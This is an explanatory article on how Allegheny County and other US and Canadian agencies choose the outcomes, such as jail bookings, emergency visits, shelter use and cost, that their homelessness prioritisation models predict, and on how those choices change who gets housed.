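# Choosing and weighting the outcomes that housing and human services prioritisation tools predict

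## What does a prioritisation tool do, and what is an outcome variable?

A prioritisation tool ranks people for a service when more of them qualify than the service can take. Cities and counties in the United States use such tools to help decide which homeless household gets the next vacant apartment. Some tools are questionnaires that give a fixed number of points for each answer. Others are statistical models that use government records to estimate how likely a person is to experience a bad event in the coming year, such as a jail booking or a return to shelter. The people who build a predictive tool have to choose which event it predicts and, if there are several, how much each one counts. Those choices strongly influence who gets a home first.

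Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model to rank homeless households since August 2020. The model gives each household a score from 1 to 10, called the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA). The county ranks households because it has too few homes for them. In 2019, about 800 longer-term housing units became available as households moved out, while the county assessed more than 2,000 households as homeless and eligible for one. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020), the methodology paper for the score, puts the gap at about 1,200 units, with roughly one vacancy for every three families and two for every five single people. Between January 2020 and January 2025, the county's stock fell from 1,810 to 1,167 beds in permanent supportive housing and from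 939 to 497 in rapid rehousing, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

### The housing and the queue for it

Permanent supportive housing is a lasting subsidised home with services. Federal regulations (eCFR) limit it to people with a disability and families with a disabled member. Rapid rehousing provides help with rent and some casework for a limited time. The county also has a small stock of bridge housing, where people can stay for up to two years while they look for a permanent home.

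During 2019, 76% of the rapid rehousing units for single people became available, compared with 21% of permanent supportive housing units (152 of 729). Permanent supportive housing had the slowest turnover because its tenants have no deadline for leaving, and it was the housing that people with the most serious needs were waiting for.

Households reach both programmes through coordinated entry, a shared intake process and waiting list for a whole area. Housing providers used to choose their own clients, and many turned away people who failed a drug test. In 2015 the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which pays for much of this housing, required local agencies to pool their referrals and put the most vulnerable first. *A Bumpy but Worthwhile Ride* (2021), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes what followed. The aim, according to the official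 then in charge, was that people should "make one phone call and tell their story one time". But staff found it hard to say no to callers, and at first the county served them in the order they called. The list grew to 2,500 names, more than the number of homeless people in the county. Providers with a vacancy sometimes had to call 20 people before anyone accepted it. One man who had joined the list because his grandmother was threatening to throw him out for not washing the dishes had washed them by the time the county offered him housing, and he declined the offer.

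First come, first served had failed, and the county needed another way to rank people. The chronically homeless were already a category in federal policy to put near the top. The eCFR's *§ 578.3 Definitions* defines a chronically homeless person as someone who has a disability and has lived on the street, in an emergency shelter or in a similar refuge for at least 12 months without a break, or on at least four occasions in three years that add up to 12 months. A break counts only if it lasts at least seven nights. A stay of under 90 days in a jail or hospital does not interrupt the total if the person went in from the street or a shelter.

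Federal rules on whom to prioritise have recently loosened. HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) cancelled its guidance on the order in which communities should fill supportive housing. In June 2026, HUD (2026) told communities that they need not reserve all of this housing for chronically homeless people and may set local priorities, though they must still run coordinated entry. A county with a scoring tool therefore has more say over whom to rank first. HUD has also tried to change what its homelessness grants pay for, but a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled against it on 20 November 2026, according to the National Homelessness Law Center's *Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time* (2026), a statement from lawyers on the winning side.

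### The questionnaire that came first

In January 2016 Allegheny County adopted the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), an interview that communities across the country were using. Staff ask about housing history, health, drug use and risky behaviour, and each answer earns points. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Los Angeles uses, in which 35 questions produce a score from 0 to 17, and a score of 8 or more used to put a person in line for permanent supportive housing.

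Allegheny County's first complaint was about the interview, which could take 45 minutes and asked people in crisis whether they had tried to harm themselves or exchanged sex for money. Someone who forgot part of their history, or didn't trust the interviewer enough to share it, got a lower score than someone with the same history who disclosed all of it. Some people disclosed everything and still got no help. The county's own databases already held much of the information. Nobody had checked whether the score identified higher-risk people in the county, and the vendor had published little about how the points were chosen.

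In Los Angeles, white clients tended to score higher than non-white clients, and research there found that the score did not measure vulnerability accurately. Los Angeles has since revised the questionnaire, and uses the score to decide who is eligible instead of who comes first. Johnston and colleagues note that the tool's creators have said repeatedly that they never meant it for matching people to housing, although many communities were using it to rank people.

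A score affects who gets housing only through the rules around it, so it is easy to mistake a fault in one for a fault in the other. In a well-known failure in Allegheny County, a family that scored 8 qualified for rapid rehousing, where units came up often, but a family that scored 9 qualified only for permanent supportive housing, where they came up less often. As a result, 48% of families with a score of 8 got a place, and families with scores from 9 to 12, who were worse off by the tool's own measure, were less likely to get one. Staff called this "the black hole". In late 2018 the county made the higher-scoring families eligible for both programmes without changing any of the tool's questions, and the share of families placed at a score of 8 fell to 17%.

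### How a predictive model differs

The people who wrote the VI-SPDAT decided how many points each answer was worth, whereas a predictive model's weights come from data on what happened to earlier applicants. The choice of which event to predict is made in only one of the steps of building such a model.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology started with 5,531 assessments of adults that the county carried out between January 2016 and March 2017. For each assessment, the researchers gathered what the county's data systems held on the person at the time, such as months in jail, days in shelter, psychiatric care and contact with child welfare. That came to more than 370 facts per person, or 1,106 for someone in a family, because they included facts about partners and children. They then marked whether a chosen event happened in the 12 months after the assessment.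 If the event is a jail booking, a person who was booked gets a 1 and everyone else gets a 0. This column of ones and zeros is the outcome variable, also called the target.

A statistical procedure then weighted the 1,106 facts to reproduce the column as closely as possible. Most facts added nothing, and the jail model kept only 34 of them. The researchers tested the finished model on 1,726 assessments they had set aside at the start. When a new household applies, software looks up the same facts, applies the weights and returns a probability.

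Choosing the outcome variable is the only step at which anyone specifies what the model is for. If someone replaces the jail column with a hospital column and leaves the other data unchanged, the procedure will find different weights and rank the same people in a different order.

With a model, staff still need to interview some people. The county estimates that it has too little data to produce a score in about 5% of cases. Staff then ask a shorter set of questions instead, many of them derived from the VI-SPDAT.

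### Reading the numbers

People who debate these tools often cite a few statistics. The 2020 jail model and its 1,726 test assessments can illustrate all of them.

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the event. Here it was 16%, or about 277 assessments followed by a jail booking within a year. A decile is a tenth of the group after sorting by score, so the top decile held about 173 assessments. Precision is the share of those flagged who go on to have the event. In the top decile it was 51%, or about 88 of the 173. Recall is the share of all those with the event who were flagged. Here it was about 31%, or about 88 of the 277.

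The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who was later booked into jail than to a randomly chosen person who was not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The jail model's AUC was 0.80.

Precision and recall are easy to misread because both depend on how common the event is. If only 5% of people have the event and the agency flags the top 10%, even a perfect model has a precision of 50%, because only half of the people flagged can have the event. Recall is also limited when the event is more common than the flag. If 16% of people have the event and the agency flags 10%, it can identify at most about 62% of them, so the jail model's 31% was half of what was attainable. The base rate does not limit the AUC in this way, but the AUC gives the same weight to mistakes near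 the bottom of the list, where nobody would get an apartment, as to mistakes at the top.

In its own test of the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59, depending on which of four events the questionnaire is supposed to predict. That is close to chance. The test is slightly unfair, since the VI-SPDAT was designed to measure vulnerability in general rather than, say, the chance of a jail booking. The figures show that the questionnaire predicts those four events poorly. They show that it measures need poorly only if the four events are a good stand-in for need, which requires a separate argument.

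### Need, records and rank

People discussing these scores often conflate what the agency cares about, what its databases record, and what the score ranks.

Allegheny County cares about the harm that people suffer when they stay homeless. The Centre for Social Data Analytics wrote that the ideal target would be either future chronic homelessness or the kinds of harm that housing is supposed to prevent. No database holds either of these in full. Databases record contact with services, such as a night in a shelter or a meeting with a street outreach team. An agency that trains a model on these contacts is using them as a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for something that matters but goes unrecorded. A woman who spends 90 nights of the winter in her car and never meets an outreach worker has a 0 in the shelter column. If there are enough people like her, the model will learn that they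 are at low risk.

The score ranks people by their predicted chance of having the recorded event, not by how badly off they are now or how much an apartment would help them. In Allegheny County, a vacancy goes to the household with the highest score on the list, with some exceptions. Some units are only for families, veterans or young adults, victims of domestic violence have separate beds, and staff can discuss a case when the score does not fit what a person has told them.

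Three invented applicants show how much then hangs on the outcome variable. Dana is 24, has two open warrants and mostly sleeps on friends' sofas. Luis is 58 and has heart failure. Ruth is 41, in fair health, and has been in and out of shelters for two years. Suppose that accurate models give them these chances over the next 12 months:

| | Jail booking | Repeated emergency room visits | Shelter stay |
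|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 45% | 8% | 25% |
| Luis | 4% | 55% | 15% |
| Ruth | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The order is Dana, Ruth, Luis by jail risk; Luis, Ruth, Dana by emergency visits; and Ruth, Dana, Luis by future shelter use. If one apartment is free, a different person would get it under each ranking, even if all the percentages are accurate. Rankings from real models also differ by outcome, though less neatly. Allegheny County's 2020 jail model had an AUC of 0.80 for jail bookings, but 0.63 when the researchers used its scores to predict frequent emergency room visits.

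## How did Allegheny County choose its first outcomes?

The 2020 score predicted three events: an inpatient mental health stay, a jail booking and frequent emergency room visits. Its designers, a team at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, trained models on seven outcomes and considered several more before choosing these three. Their methodology paper gives a reason for each rejection, but some reasons are stronger than others.

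*Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues, 2020), an outside audit of the score, quotes a 2019 county statement that housing should go to people at the highest risk of harm who would also probably stay homeless without it. The county summed this up as finding the people with the "largest harms avoided" through services. In 2020, however, the team treated its two ideal targets, harm and future chronic homelessness, as alternatives.

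That is a stricter standard than risk of harm alone. A man might be likely to go to jail next year but also likely to move in with his brother next month. His risk of harm is high, but he will probably not stay homeless, so giving him the apartment may prevent very little harm.

### Four candidate harms

The designers listed the harms that research associates with having no safe place to live: poor mental and physical health, substance use, domestic abuse, sexual violence and other victimisation, and involvement with the criminal justice system. They then looked for a recorded event that could stand in for each harm, and found four such events.

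| Event in the 12 months after assessment | What it stood for | Share of assessments |
|---|---|---|
| At least one inpatient mental health stay paid for by Medicaid | Undertreated mental illness | 16% |
| At least one booking into the county jail | Involvement with the criminal justice system | 16% |
| Frequent emergency room visits | Unmanaged crises in physical health | 21% |
| At least one contact with substance use services | Substance abuse | 29% |

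The threshold for emergency room visits is unclear. The designers' 2020 paper defines it as "more than four" visits but labels it "4+". The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote "four or more" in its August 2020 answers to frequently asked questions, as did Kithulgoda, Kulick and colleagues in *Implementing a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Homeless Services*, a poster the designers presented in 2019. The base rate was 20.5% on the poster and 20.6% in the paper, for nearly the same set of assessments. If the threshold had really changed from "four or more" to "more than four", people with exactly four visits would no longer have counted and the rate should have fallen, so the difference is probably only in the wording.

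The team dropped other candidates earlier. According to Castillo and colleagues, the team tried contact with mental health crisis services, but this correlated so strongly with inpatient stays that it would have added little. Gambling overlapped with mental illness and substance use. The team thought a child's placement in foster care was worth trying as a harm specific to families, but it was not among the final outcomes.

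The designers kept several outcomes because no single model predicted all the harms well. The mental health model, for example, had an AUC of 0.74 for frequent emergency visits but only 0.67 for jail bookings. *Predictive Risk Modeling to Identify Homeless Clients at Risk for Prioritizing Services* (Kithulgoda, Vaithianathan and Culhane, 2022) later described the aim of such a model as finding clients who would go through "multiple adversities".

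### Death as an outside check

Death is an obvious outcome to consider because it is plainly a harm and the county records it whether or not the person ever used a service, but it was rare among the adults assessed. Only 1.5% died within 12 months of their assessment, or about 83 deaths in 5,531 assessments. That is very few for training a model that can use up to 1,106 facts about each person. The designers also saw an ethical problem in how staff would explain a score for risk of death to a caller.

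They decided to use deaths to test the other models instead. They ranked people with each model, took the top tenth, and divided that group's death rate by the death rate among everyone else. A ratio of 1 means the model's high scorers die as often as other people. The 95% interval around each ratio gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Model | AUC | Death ratio, top tenth against the rest (95% interval) | Kept? |
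|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | 0.83 | 2.55 (1.52 to 4.28) | Yes |
| Mental health inpatient stay | 0.84 | 2.20 (1.31 to 3.70) | Yes |
| Jail booking | 0.80 | 1.82 (1.05 to 3.15) | Yes |
| Substance use services | 0.86 | 1.53 (0.85 to 2.78) | No |
| Homelessness, proxy 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 (0.47 to 1.98) | No |
| Homelessness, proxy 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 (0.23 to 1.42) | No |
| Homelessness, proxy 3 | 0.66 | 0.58 (0.23 to 1.42) | No |

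The designers left people who had received housing out of the four harm models, since housing might have kept some of them alive. That left 4,324 assessments. They checked the homelessness models on the 1,726 test assessments.

Part of the ethical problem remained. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the same ratio for the combined score, 3.61 (2.12 to 6.16), so a caller who learns that she scored 10 can look up what that implies about her chance of dying.

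### Why substance use went and jail stayed

The substance use model was the most accurate of the four, but the designers gave two reasons for dropping it. First, a person who enters treatment has a problem but is also getting help with it, so entering treatment is partly a good sign. They contrasted this with an unplanned psychiatric admission or repeated emergency visits, which suggest that someone's ordinary medical care is poor. Second, the death ratio was 1.53, with an interval that includes 1. This surprised them, given the number of opioid deaths, and they suspected that contact with treatment services was a poor stand-in for drug use itself.

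Castillo and colleagues report a different reason, that the outcome "undermined prediction accuracy level". That is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.86, unless they meant the accuracy of the combined score.

The death ratio is a weak reason for treating substance use and jail differently. The interval starts at 1.05 for jail and 0.85 for substance use, so only the jail interval excludes 1, but the two overlap almost entirely. The published figures imply about 14 deaths in the jail model's top tenth and about 12 in the substance use model's. A difference of two deaths among more than 4,000 assessments is too small to show that one outcome is a better sign of harm than the other.

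The 2019 poster, produced when substance use was still part of the combined score, supports the same conclusion. Kithulgoda and colleagues reported death ratios of 1.83 for jail and 1.67 for substance use. Among Black clients, the ratios were 1.41 and 1.36, with no intervals given. The combined score had a ratio of 3.59 with substance use and 3.61 in the county's later figure without it, so dropping the outcome made almost no difference by the designers' own test.

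The remaining argument is that treatment can be a good sign, which is a sound reason to drop substance use whatever the death figures show. The same reasoning supports using jail bookings as an outcome better than the ratio of 1.82 does, because nobody regards a booking as good news for the person booked. However, a booking also depends on whom the police choose to arrest.

### Why the designers gave up on homelessness

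Future homelessness was harder to define. The federal definition of chronic homelessness looks back over three years, and the designers could follow people for only one. They tried three substitutes:

- Proxy 1 required contact with a shelter or street outreach team in at least four separate months of the following 12. About 10% of assessments met it.
- Proxy 2 counted contact with either service after the first 60 days, and 21% met it. The designers skipped those days because many people were already living in a shelter when staff assessed them.
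- Proxy 3 also counted bridge housing, rapid rehousing and permanent supportive housing, and 33% met it.

Each definition can misrepresent the risk of people who got housed. Someone who moves into an apartment usually stops using shelters, so under proxies 1 and 2 she looks as if she was never at much risk. Under proxy 3, the apartment counts as contact, so her label is 1. The rise from 21% to 33% comes from people whose only later contact was with a housing programme, so a model trained on proxy 3 is partly predicting who will be given a home.

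The records also don't show what happened to many of the people who were not housed. About 85% of them did not call the intake service again, use a shelter or have contact with an outreach team within a year. The designers said these people appeared to "self-resolve". Some presumably found somewhere to live, but others may have left the county or slept in a car.

The designers said they rejected all three proxies because the proxy models were less accurate than the harm models, and because the people the proxy models ranked highest were, if anything, less likely to die.

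The gap in accuracy is real, but it does little to decide which outcome to predict, because an agency may reasonably prefer a rougher prediction of the outcome it cares about to a more accurate prediction of something else. The county later accepted an AUC of 0.71 when it brought homelessness back as a target. It has also built a model that identifies people likely to have an extended shelter stay, and over 40% of those in the highest-risk group go on to have one, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*. For proxy 1, the closest of the 2020 substitutes, precision in the top tenth was 26%, though the two definitions differ.

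The death ratios are even weaker evidence. All three intervals include 1. A ratio of 0.58 corresponds to about five deaths in the top tenth of the test group, compared with about eight in an average tenth.

The designers attributed the low ratios partly to survivor bias. Proxy 1 requires shelter contact in four separate months of the year after assessment, so a man who is assessed in January and dies in March cannot meet it. They acknowledged that the harm models have a version of the same problem but still identify people at higher risk of death.

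Survivor bias probably explains less than they suggest. The designers had put everyone who died into the test set, because nobody could observe a full year of outcomes for them. The models therefore never trained on the zeros recorded for people who had died, and could not learn from them that frail people "avoid" shelters. The bias could have lowered the measured accuracy, since a person whom the model ranked high but who died early counts as a wrong prediction. It is less clear how the bias could have lowered the ranking of people who were going to die.

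The designers concluded from these results that people whom the records show as homeless for a long time are unlikely to be those at highest risk of true homelessness, but this doesn't follow. Someone with shelter or outreach contact in four separate months really was homeless in those months. The records' flaw is that they miss other people, such as those who sleep in cars. A low death rate among shelter users doesn't show that they are the wrong people to house. The designers had named homelessness as an ideal target in its own right, but rejected it because it did not track a different harm.

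The county partly made up for the loss by putting the chronically homeless person first when two people have the same score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020). But this tie-break is based on past homelessness, and it doesn't help a chronically homeless person who scores one point lower.

There were early signs that the score would miss some of the risk of homelessness. On the 2019 poster, Kithulgoda and colleagues reported that people in the top tenth of the combined score were 1.36 times as likely as the rest to meet proxy 1, which meant spending months in shelters. Among Black clients the ratio was 0.71, so high scorers were less likely than the rest to meet it. The auditors considered whether the three outcomes would fail to measure the risk of homelessness, and rated that danger as low. When the county later tested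 the score against any shelter or outreach contact within a year, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026).

### What a death rate can settle

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services took the ratio of 3.61 as a sign that its outcomes were "a good proxy for harm if left unhoused". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people with high scores die more often. That finding has lasted, with the department reporting a newer ratio of 2.09 (1.57 to 2.60) in January 2026. A check like this is useful because it could have shown that high scorers clearly died less often than everyone else, which would have given the designers good reason to worry about their choice of outcomes.

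But the check favours outcomes related to illness. A man with heart failure goes to the emergency room often and has a high chance of dying, and both would be true even if he owned a house. To show that staying homeless causes the extra deaths, the designers would have needed to compare people who stayed homeless with similar people who got housing, but they had left out those who got housing.

Death rates also can't be used to choose between sets of outcomes that identify equally frail people. The county's 2026 report compares the old score with the new one, in which homelessness has half the weight. The two scores serve quite different purposes, but death rates among people scoring 8 to 10 were almost the same: 4.5% under the old score and 4.4% under the new one, including 2.5% and 2.4% from overdoses. The share of high scorers who had another spell of recorded homelessness differed much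 more, at 41% under the old score and 56% under the new one.

### Domestic violence

Neither the three outcomes nor the death check captures nonfatal beatings. The designers considered using experience of violence or sexual violence as an outcome but dropped it because the county's databases had no usable record of it. They acknowledged the gap and relied on eligibility rules to fill it.

Staff ask every caller whether domestic violence is the reason for their homelessness, and some beds are only for people who say yes. For 2019–20, the designers expected 144 shorter-term places for families to come free, of which 71 were reserved for victims of domestic violence. They expected 314 such places for single people, of which 39 were reserved for victims. None of the 149 permanent supportive housing units they expected to come free was reserved for victims.

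The rules seem to have maintained the number of domestic violence victims housed. The designers simulated a year of vacancies twice, once with the new score and once with the VI-SPDAT, using the same rules both times. People who had reported domestic violence got 135 places with the new score and 134 with the VI-SPDAT.

Those totals include only people who told staff about the violence. The county had turned away from the VI-SPDAT partly because it depended on what frightened people were willing to disclose, but the county still relies on disclosure to identify domestic violence. The score also helps decide which victim gets a reserved bed first. A woman whose partner is looking for her, but who has never been to jail or a psychiatric ward, can wait behind another victim who has.

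The audit could not have detected this problem because it counted errors against jail bookings, hospital stays and emergency visits. A low-risk prediction for a woman whose partner injured her counts as correct if she had none of those events. Castillo and colleagues found that the models missed slightly more of the women who went on to have one of these three outcomes than of the men. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that, after it applied its rules, the remaining disadvantage fell mainly on single women, but it counted errors against the same outcomes. The 2025 update did not add violence as an outcome either.

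### The November 2020 retraining

The county planned to have the score rebuilt after a year, but the pandemic forced an earlier change. Jail bookings and emergency visits had fallen, so new applicants had fewer of either on their recent records than the people in the training data. In November the county retrained the models to restore their performance, using 9,213 rows of data from January 2017 to September 2019. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* confirms that the county kept the same three outcomes. They remained the basis of the score until August 2025.

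## What do other tools predict?

Most models in this field have a different target from the 2020 AHA. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) covers 57 papers and reports that describe 58 algorithms. Twenty-three algorithms predicted homelessness itself, the most common target. Only eight predicted related harms such as emergency room visits and psychiatric admissions, and that group also includes models of sustained homelessness. Fifteen matched people to services, seven identified influential homeless youth who could, for example, spread information about HIV, and six predicted which service a person would use next. These counts add up to 59, so one algorithm was probably counted twice.

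The review has no category for death or public cost, though both have guided who gets housing. An agency usually chooses which event to predict based on what it hopes to achieve. An agency that wants to save lives would naturally predict risk of death. A county that wants to cut its hospital and jail bills needs to know who will incur high costs, while one that wants fewer people in shelters needs to know who is about to enter one. Psychiatric admissions and similar service contacts suit an agency trying to prevent crises, as Allegheny County was in 2020.

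The table compares seven tools whose developers fitted them to what happened to earlier clients.

| Tool | Event predicted | Window | Purpose | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara County triage model | Being in the costliest tenth of homeless people | 1 year | Choose tenants for permanent supportive housing | AUC 0.80; precision 47% in the top 5% |
| New York family model | Entering a shelter | Time until entry | Choose families for prevention services | Would have picked at-risk families better than staff did |
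| Los Angeles County prevention model | Any record of homelessness | 18 months | Find housed people to offer money and casework | Precision 24%; base rate 7% |
| London, Ontario, model | Chronic homelessness | 6 months | Alert staff to shelter clients at risk | Precision similar to a Calgary model's 65% |
| Allegheny rental assistance model | Any use of homelessness services | 12 months | Choose tenants facing eviction for help with rent | Precision 20% in the top 100; base rate 2% |
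| Allegheny mental health housing score | Psychiatric inpatient stay; frequent emergency visits | 12 months | Decide who joins the waiting list | AUC 0.66 and 0.80 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster placement | 2 years | Help staff decide which reports to investigate | AUC 0.74 |

These results are little help in deciding which outcome is best to predict. The rental model improves more on picking people at random than Santa Clara's does, although its precision is 20% and Santa Clara's is 47%. This is because only about one tenant in fifty becomes homeless, whereas one person in ten is in the costliest tenth by definition.

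### Death and public cost

The Vulnerability Index, a street survey that came before the VI-SPDAT, was designed to find the homeless people most likely to die. Its designers used a checklist of conditions that medical research had linked to early death, such as liver and kidney disease. They did not train a model, so the index had no prediction window. The VI-SPDAT partly shares this aim. Its makers describe it as predicting only housing stability and mortality, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Housing Assistance Screening Tool*, a leaflet for a competing product.

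"Vulnerability" can mean more than risk of death, so the Los Angeles researchers who worked on replacing the VI-SPDAT had to choose a recorded event to represent it before they could test a new score.

Public cost is easier to define. *Model-Based Triage of Permanent Supportive Housing in Santa Clara County* (Carlen, Toros and Flaming, 2018) describes a model that the Economic Roundtable, a research organisation, built for the California county. Earlier work there had suggested that 5% of homeless people accounted for 47% of public spending on homeless people. If the county housed that 5%, the savings on jails and hospitals might pay for the housing.

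The model uses two years of a person's records to predict whether they will be in the costliest tenth the next year. Its strongest single predictors are spending more than three months in jail in the past year, which multiplies the odds by 2.12, and being arrested in the past year, which multiplies them by 1.98. Being over 45 lowers the odds by 14%, all else equal, whereas it would almost certainly raise a score for risk of death. A 60-year-old with a failing liver who avoids hospitals could rank near the top by risk of death but near the bottom by predicted cost.

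High costs don't always last. In one test, the model correctly flagged 1,107 people, but 297 of them were outside the costliest tenth for the next two years. Their average annual cost fell from about $75,000 to $11,000. But about 40% of the people the model had wrongly flagged had high costs later.

The projected savings also depend on how much housing is assumed to reduce service costs. Carlen and colleagues put the cost of supportive housing at $18,500 a year and assumed, based on an earlier study in Los Angeles, that it reduces costs by 68% for the people with the highest service costs. They estimated that housing the 2,110 people with the highest scores would save a net $21.5 million in a year. With the same cost figures, the saving would disappear if the reduction were only 44%.

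### Becoming homeless for the first time, or again

In 2020 the AHA's designers struggled to define future homelessness, partly because the people they were scoring were already homeless. A model for people who still have a home avoids much of this difficulty, because entering a shelter is a clear change for them.

*Homelessness prediction models in high-income countries* (Stängl, Baniunaite and colleagues, 2025) found 25 models in 15 studies. Researchers had tested only two of the models on a separate group of people. Both came from New York, where Shinn and colleagues published a model in 2013 for families seeking help from a prevention programme. They used Cox regression, which models how soon an event happens instead of whether it happens by a fixed date, and also produced a short version that staff could score without a computer.

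Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) report in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* that the New York model, which used 15 risk factors, would have picked out at-risk families better than staff did. Their own study was in Allegheny County, where tenants facing eviction have to ask for help with rent and then wait their turn. About 75 tenants in each monthly group became homeless within a year, and about 50 of them had never asked for help.

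Vajiac and colleagues scored every tenant with a recent eviction case, whether or not the tenant had called the county. They selected 100 at a time because the county could help about that many each month. On average, 20 of the 100 went on to use homelessness services within 12 months. When the researchers approximated the existing waiting list by picking the tenants who had waited longest since a court allowed their eviction, only three went on to use those services.

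Most of that improvement does not require machine learning. Ranking tenants by how recently they had used homelessness services found 15 out of 100. The larger gains came from targeting future homelessness and from including people who had not asked for help. At the time, the county had not tested whether paying these tenants' rent would keep them housed, and the researchers were planning a randomised trial.

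Los Angeles County also looks for people who have not asked for help. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built a model that searches county records for people at risk of homelessness. The model looks 18 months ahead, according to LAist. In data on about 47,000 people who received county services, 24% of those flagged as high-risk became homeless, compared with 7% of the whole group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025).

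Staff then write to or phone people on the list. *L.A. County fends off homelessness with an assist from A.I*, an article from the National Association of Counties, describes a woman with credit card debt and a heating bill she couldn't pay, who learned from a letter that she could get help. The programme gives people about $6,500 on average over four to six months, along with casework.

Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025), in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, published the latest results. During the pilot, staff tried to reach 1,620 people and enrolled 335 of them. The researchers compared these 335 with the people who did not enroll, over 18 months, and adjusted for differences in their records. They used two definitions of homelessness:

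| Definition | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) | Relative difference | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used interim housing or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | 71% lower | 4.4 |
| Any record of homelessness in benefits, health or homelessness data | 26.6% | 30.9% | 14% lower | 4.3 |

The headline figure was the 71% relative difference under the narrow definition. That is larger than the 14% difference under the broad definition mainly because so few people meet the narrow one (six of those enrolled, or 1.8%). The gap in percentage points is almost the same under both. The model predicts the broadly defined outcome, which is also the main outcome of the county's formal evaluation, and the 14% difference in that outcome was not statistically significant.

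Neither difference shows that the programme worked, because people were not enrolled at random. Those who joined had less involvement with the criminal justice system beforehand, for example, and may have differed in ways that the records don't show. The county began a randomised trial in February 2023, with results due in 2027.

The comparison also helps explain why the AHA's designers had trouble in 2020. In the group that did not enroll, about five times as many people counted as homeless under the broad definition as under the narrow one, so a model that predicted only shelter and outreach contacts would have missed roughly 80% of the homelessness that appeared in Los Angeles's combined records. All three proxies that Allegheny County rejected also relied on contact with homelessness or housing programmes.

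### Predicting chronic homelessness

A tool developed for London, Ontario, has a narrower target. *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness* (2020) describes a neural network that predicts whether someone will become chronically homeless in the next six months. The model was trained on records from more than a dozen shelters and related services. The aim is to help people before they have spent enough time in shelters to count as chronically homeless.

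Canada's definition of chronic homelessness requires 180 days of homelessness in the past year, or 546 days over three years. In *Predicting Chronic Homelessness*, Messier, John and Malik (2021) point out that if a model predicts a definition like this as a yes-or-no outcome, flagging someone who goes on to spend 179 days homeless counts as just as bad a mistake as flagging someone who spends one day homeless, though an agency with an apartment to fill would not consider them equally bad.

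They tested this on records of 18,398 people who used a large shelter in Calgary, of whom 8.4% became chronically homeless. They compared a neural network with a rule, which staff could apply in a spreadsheet, that flags anyone who sleeps in the shelter on at least 67 of their first 90 days. The network had slightly better precision (65% compared with 61%), but it flagged only 546 of the 1,549 people who became chronically homeless, while the rule flagged 1,526.

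This comparison slightly favours the rule, since it flagged about three times as many people and the network would have found more with a lower cut-off. The rule's success is also unsurprising, because someone who has already slept in a shelter 67 times is more than a third of the way to 180. Still, the people the two methods flagged had similar histories, with a median of 362 nights in the shelter for the rule and 394 for the network. This is good evidence that many of the people flagged "wrongly" had long shelter stays.

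Messier and colleagues report that London's model had similar precision to their network and found a larger share of the people who became chronically homeless.

### A second Allegheny score, without jail

Allegheny County changed the outcomes when it built a score for supervised housing, such as group homes with staff on site day and night. In January 2023 it began scoring people with serious mental illness who wanted a place in this housing. The score uses the AHA's models for psychiatric stays and emergency visits. It leaves out the jail model because a person's predicted risk of jail had little correlation with suicide and self-harm, death or the use of crisis services, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Prioritizing Admission to Mental Health Housing Services* (2023).

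The county started with the harms this housing is supposed to prevent and dropped an outcome that did not track them. This is a better way to choose outcomes than asking which event is easiest to predict. The county's finding also raises a question about the AHA, which kept jail partly because its high scorers were more likely to die. Both results can be true, since one comes from homeless adults in general and the other from people on a mental health waiting list. But they show that an outcome's value depends on who is applying and for what.

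The models' accuracy also depended on the population they were applied to. When the county tested them on 857 referrals, the emergency room model had an AUC of 0.80, close to its 0.83 among homeless adults, but the psychiatric model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.66. This is probably because everyone eligible for this housing has a serious mental illness, so a history of psychiatric treatment does little to distinguish applicants.

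People with high combined scores were more likely to go to hospital for self-harm or a suicide attempt and to use crisis services. They also died more often, but with only about 15 deaths in the sample, the difference could have been due to chance.

Meanwhile, the AHA's designers were offering its original outcomes to other communities. A leaflet from the Centre for Social Data Analytics advertises a tool that combines homelessness records with about 15 questions, and gives the same three events as examples of what the tool predicts. The leaflet also says staff can identify people at risk of harms that include chronic homelessness. That is a bold claim, given how poorly Allegheny County's own 2020 score predicted later shelter or outreach contact.

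### Foster placement as a stand-in for harm

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool raises similar questions in child welfare. When someone reports suspected child neglect to the county, staff use the tool's score to help decide whether to investigate. A high score makes an investigation more likely, unlike a high AHA score, which can get a family an apartment.

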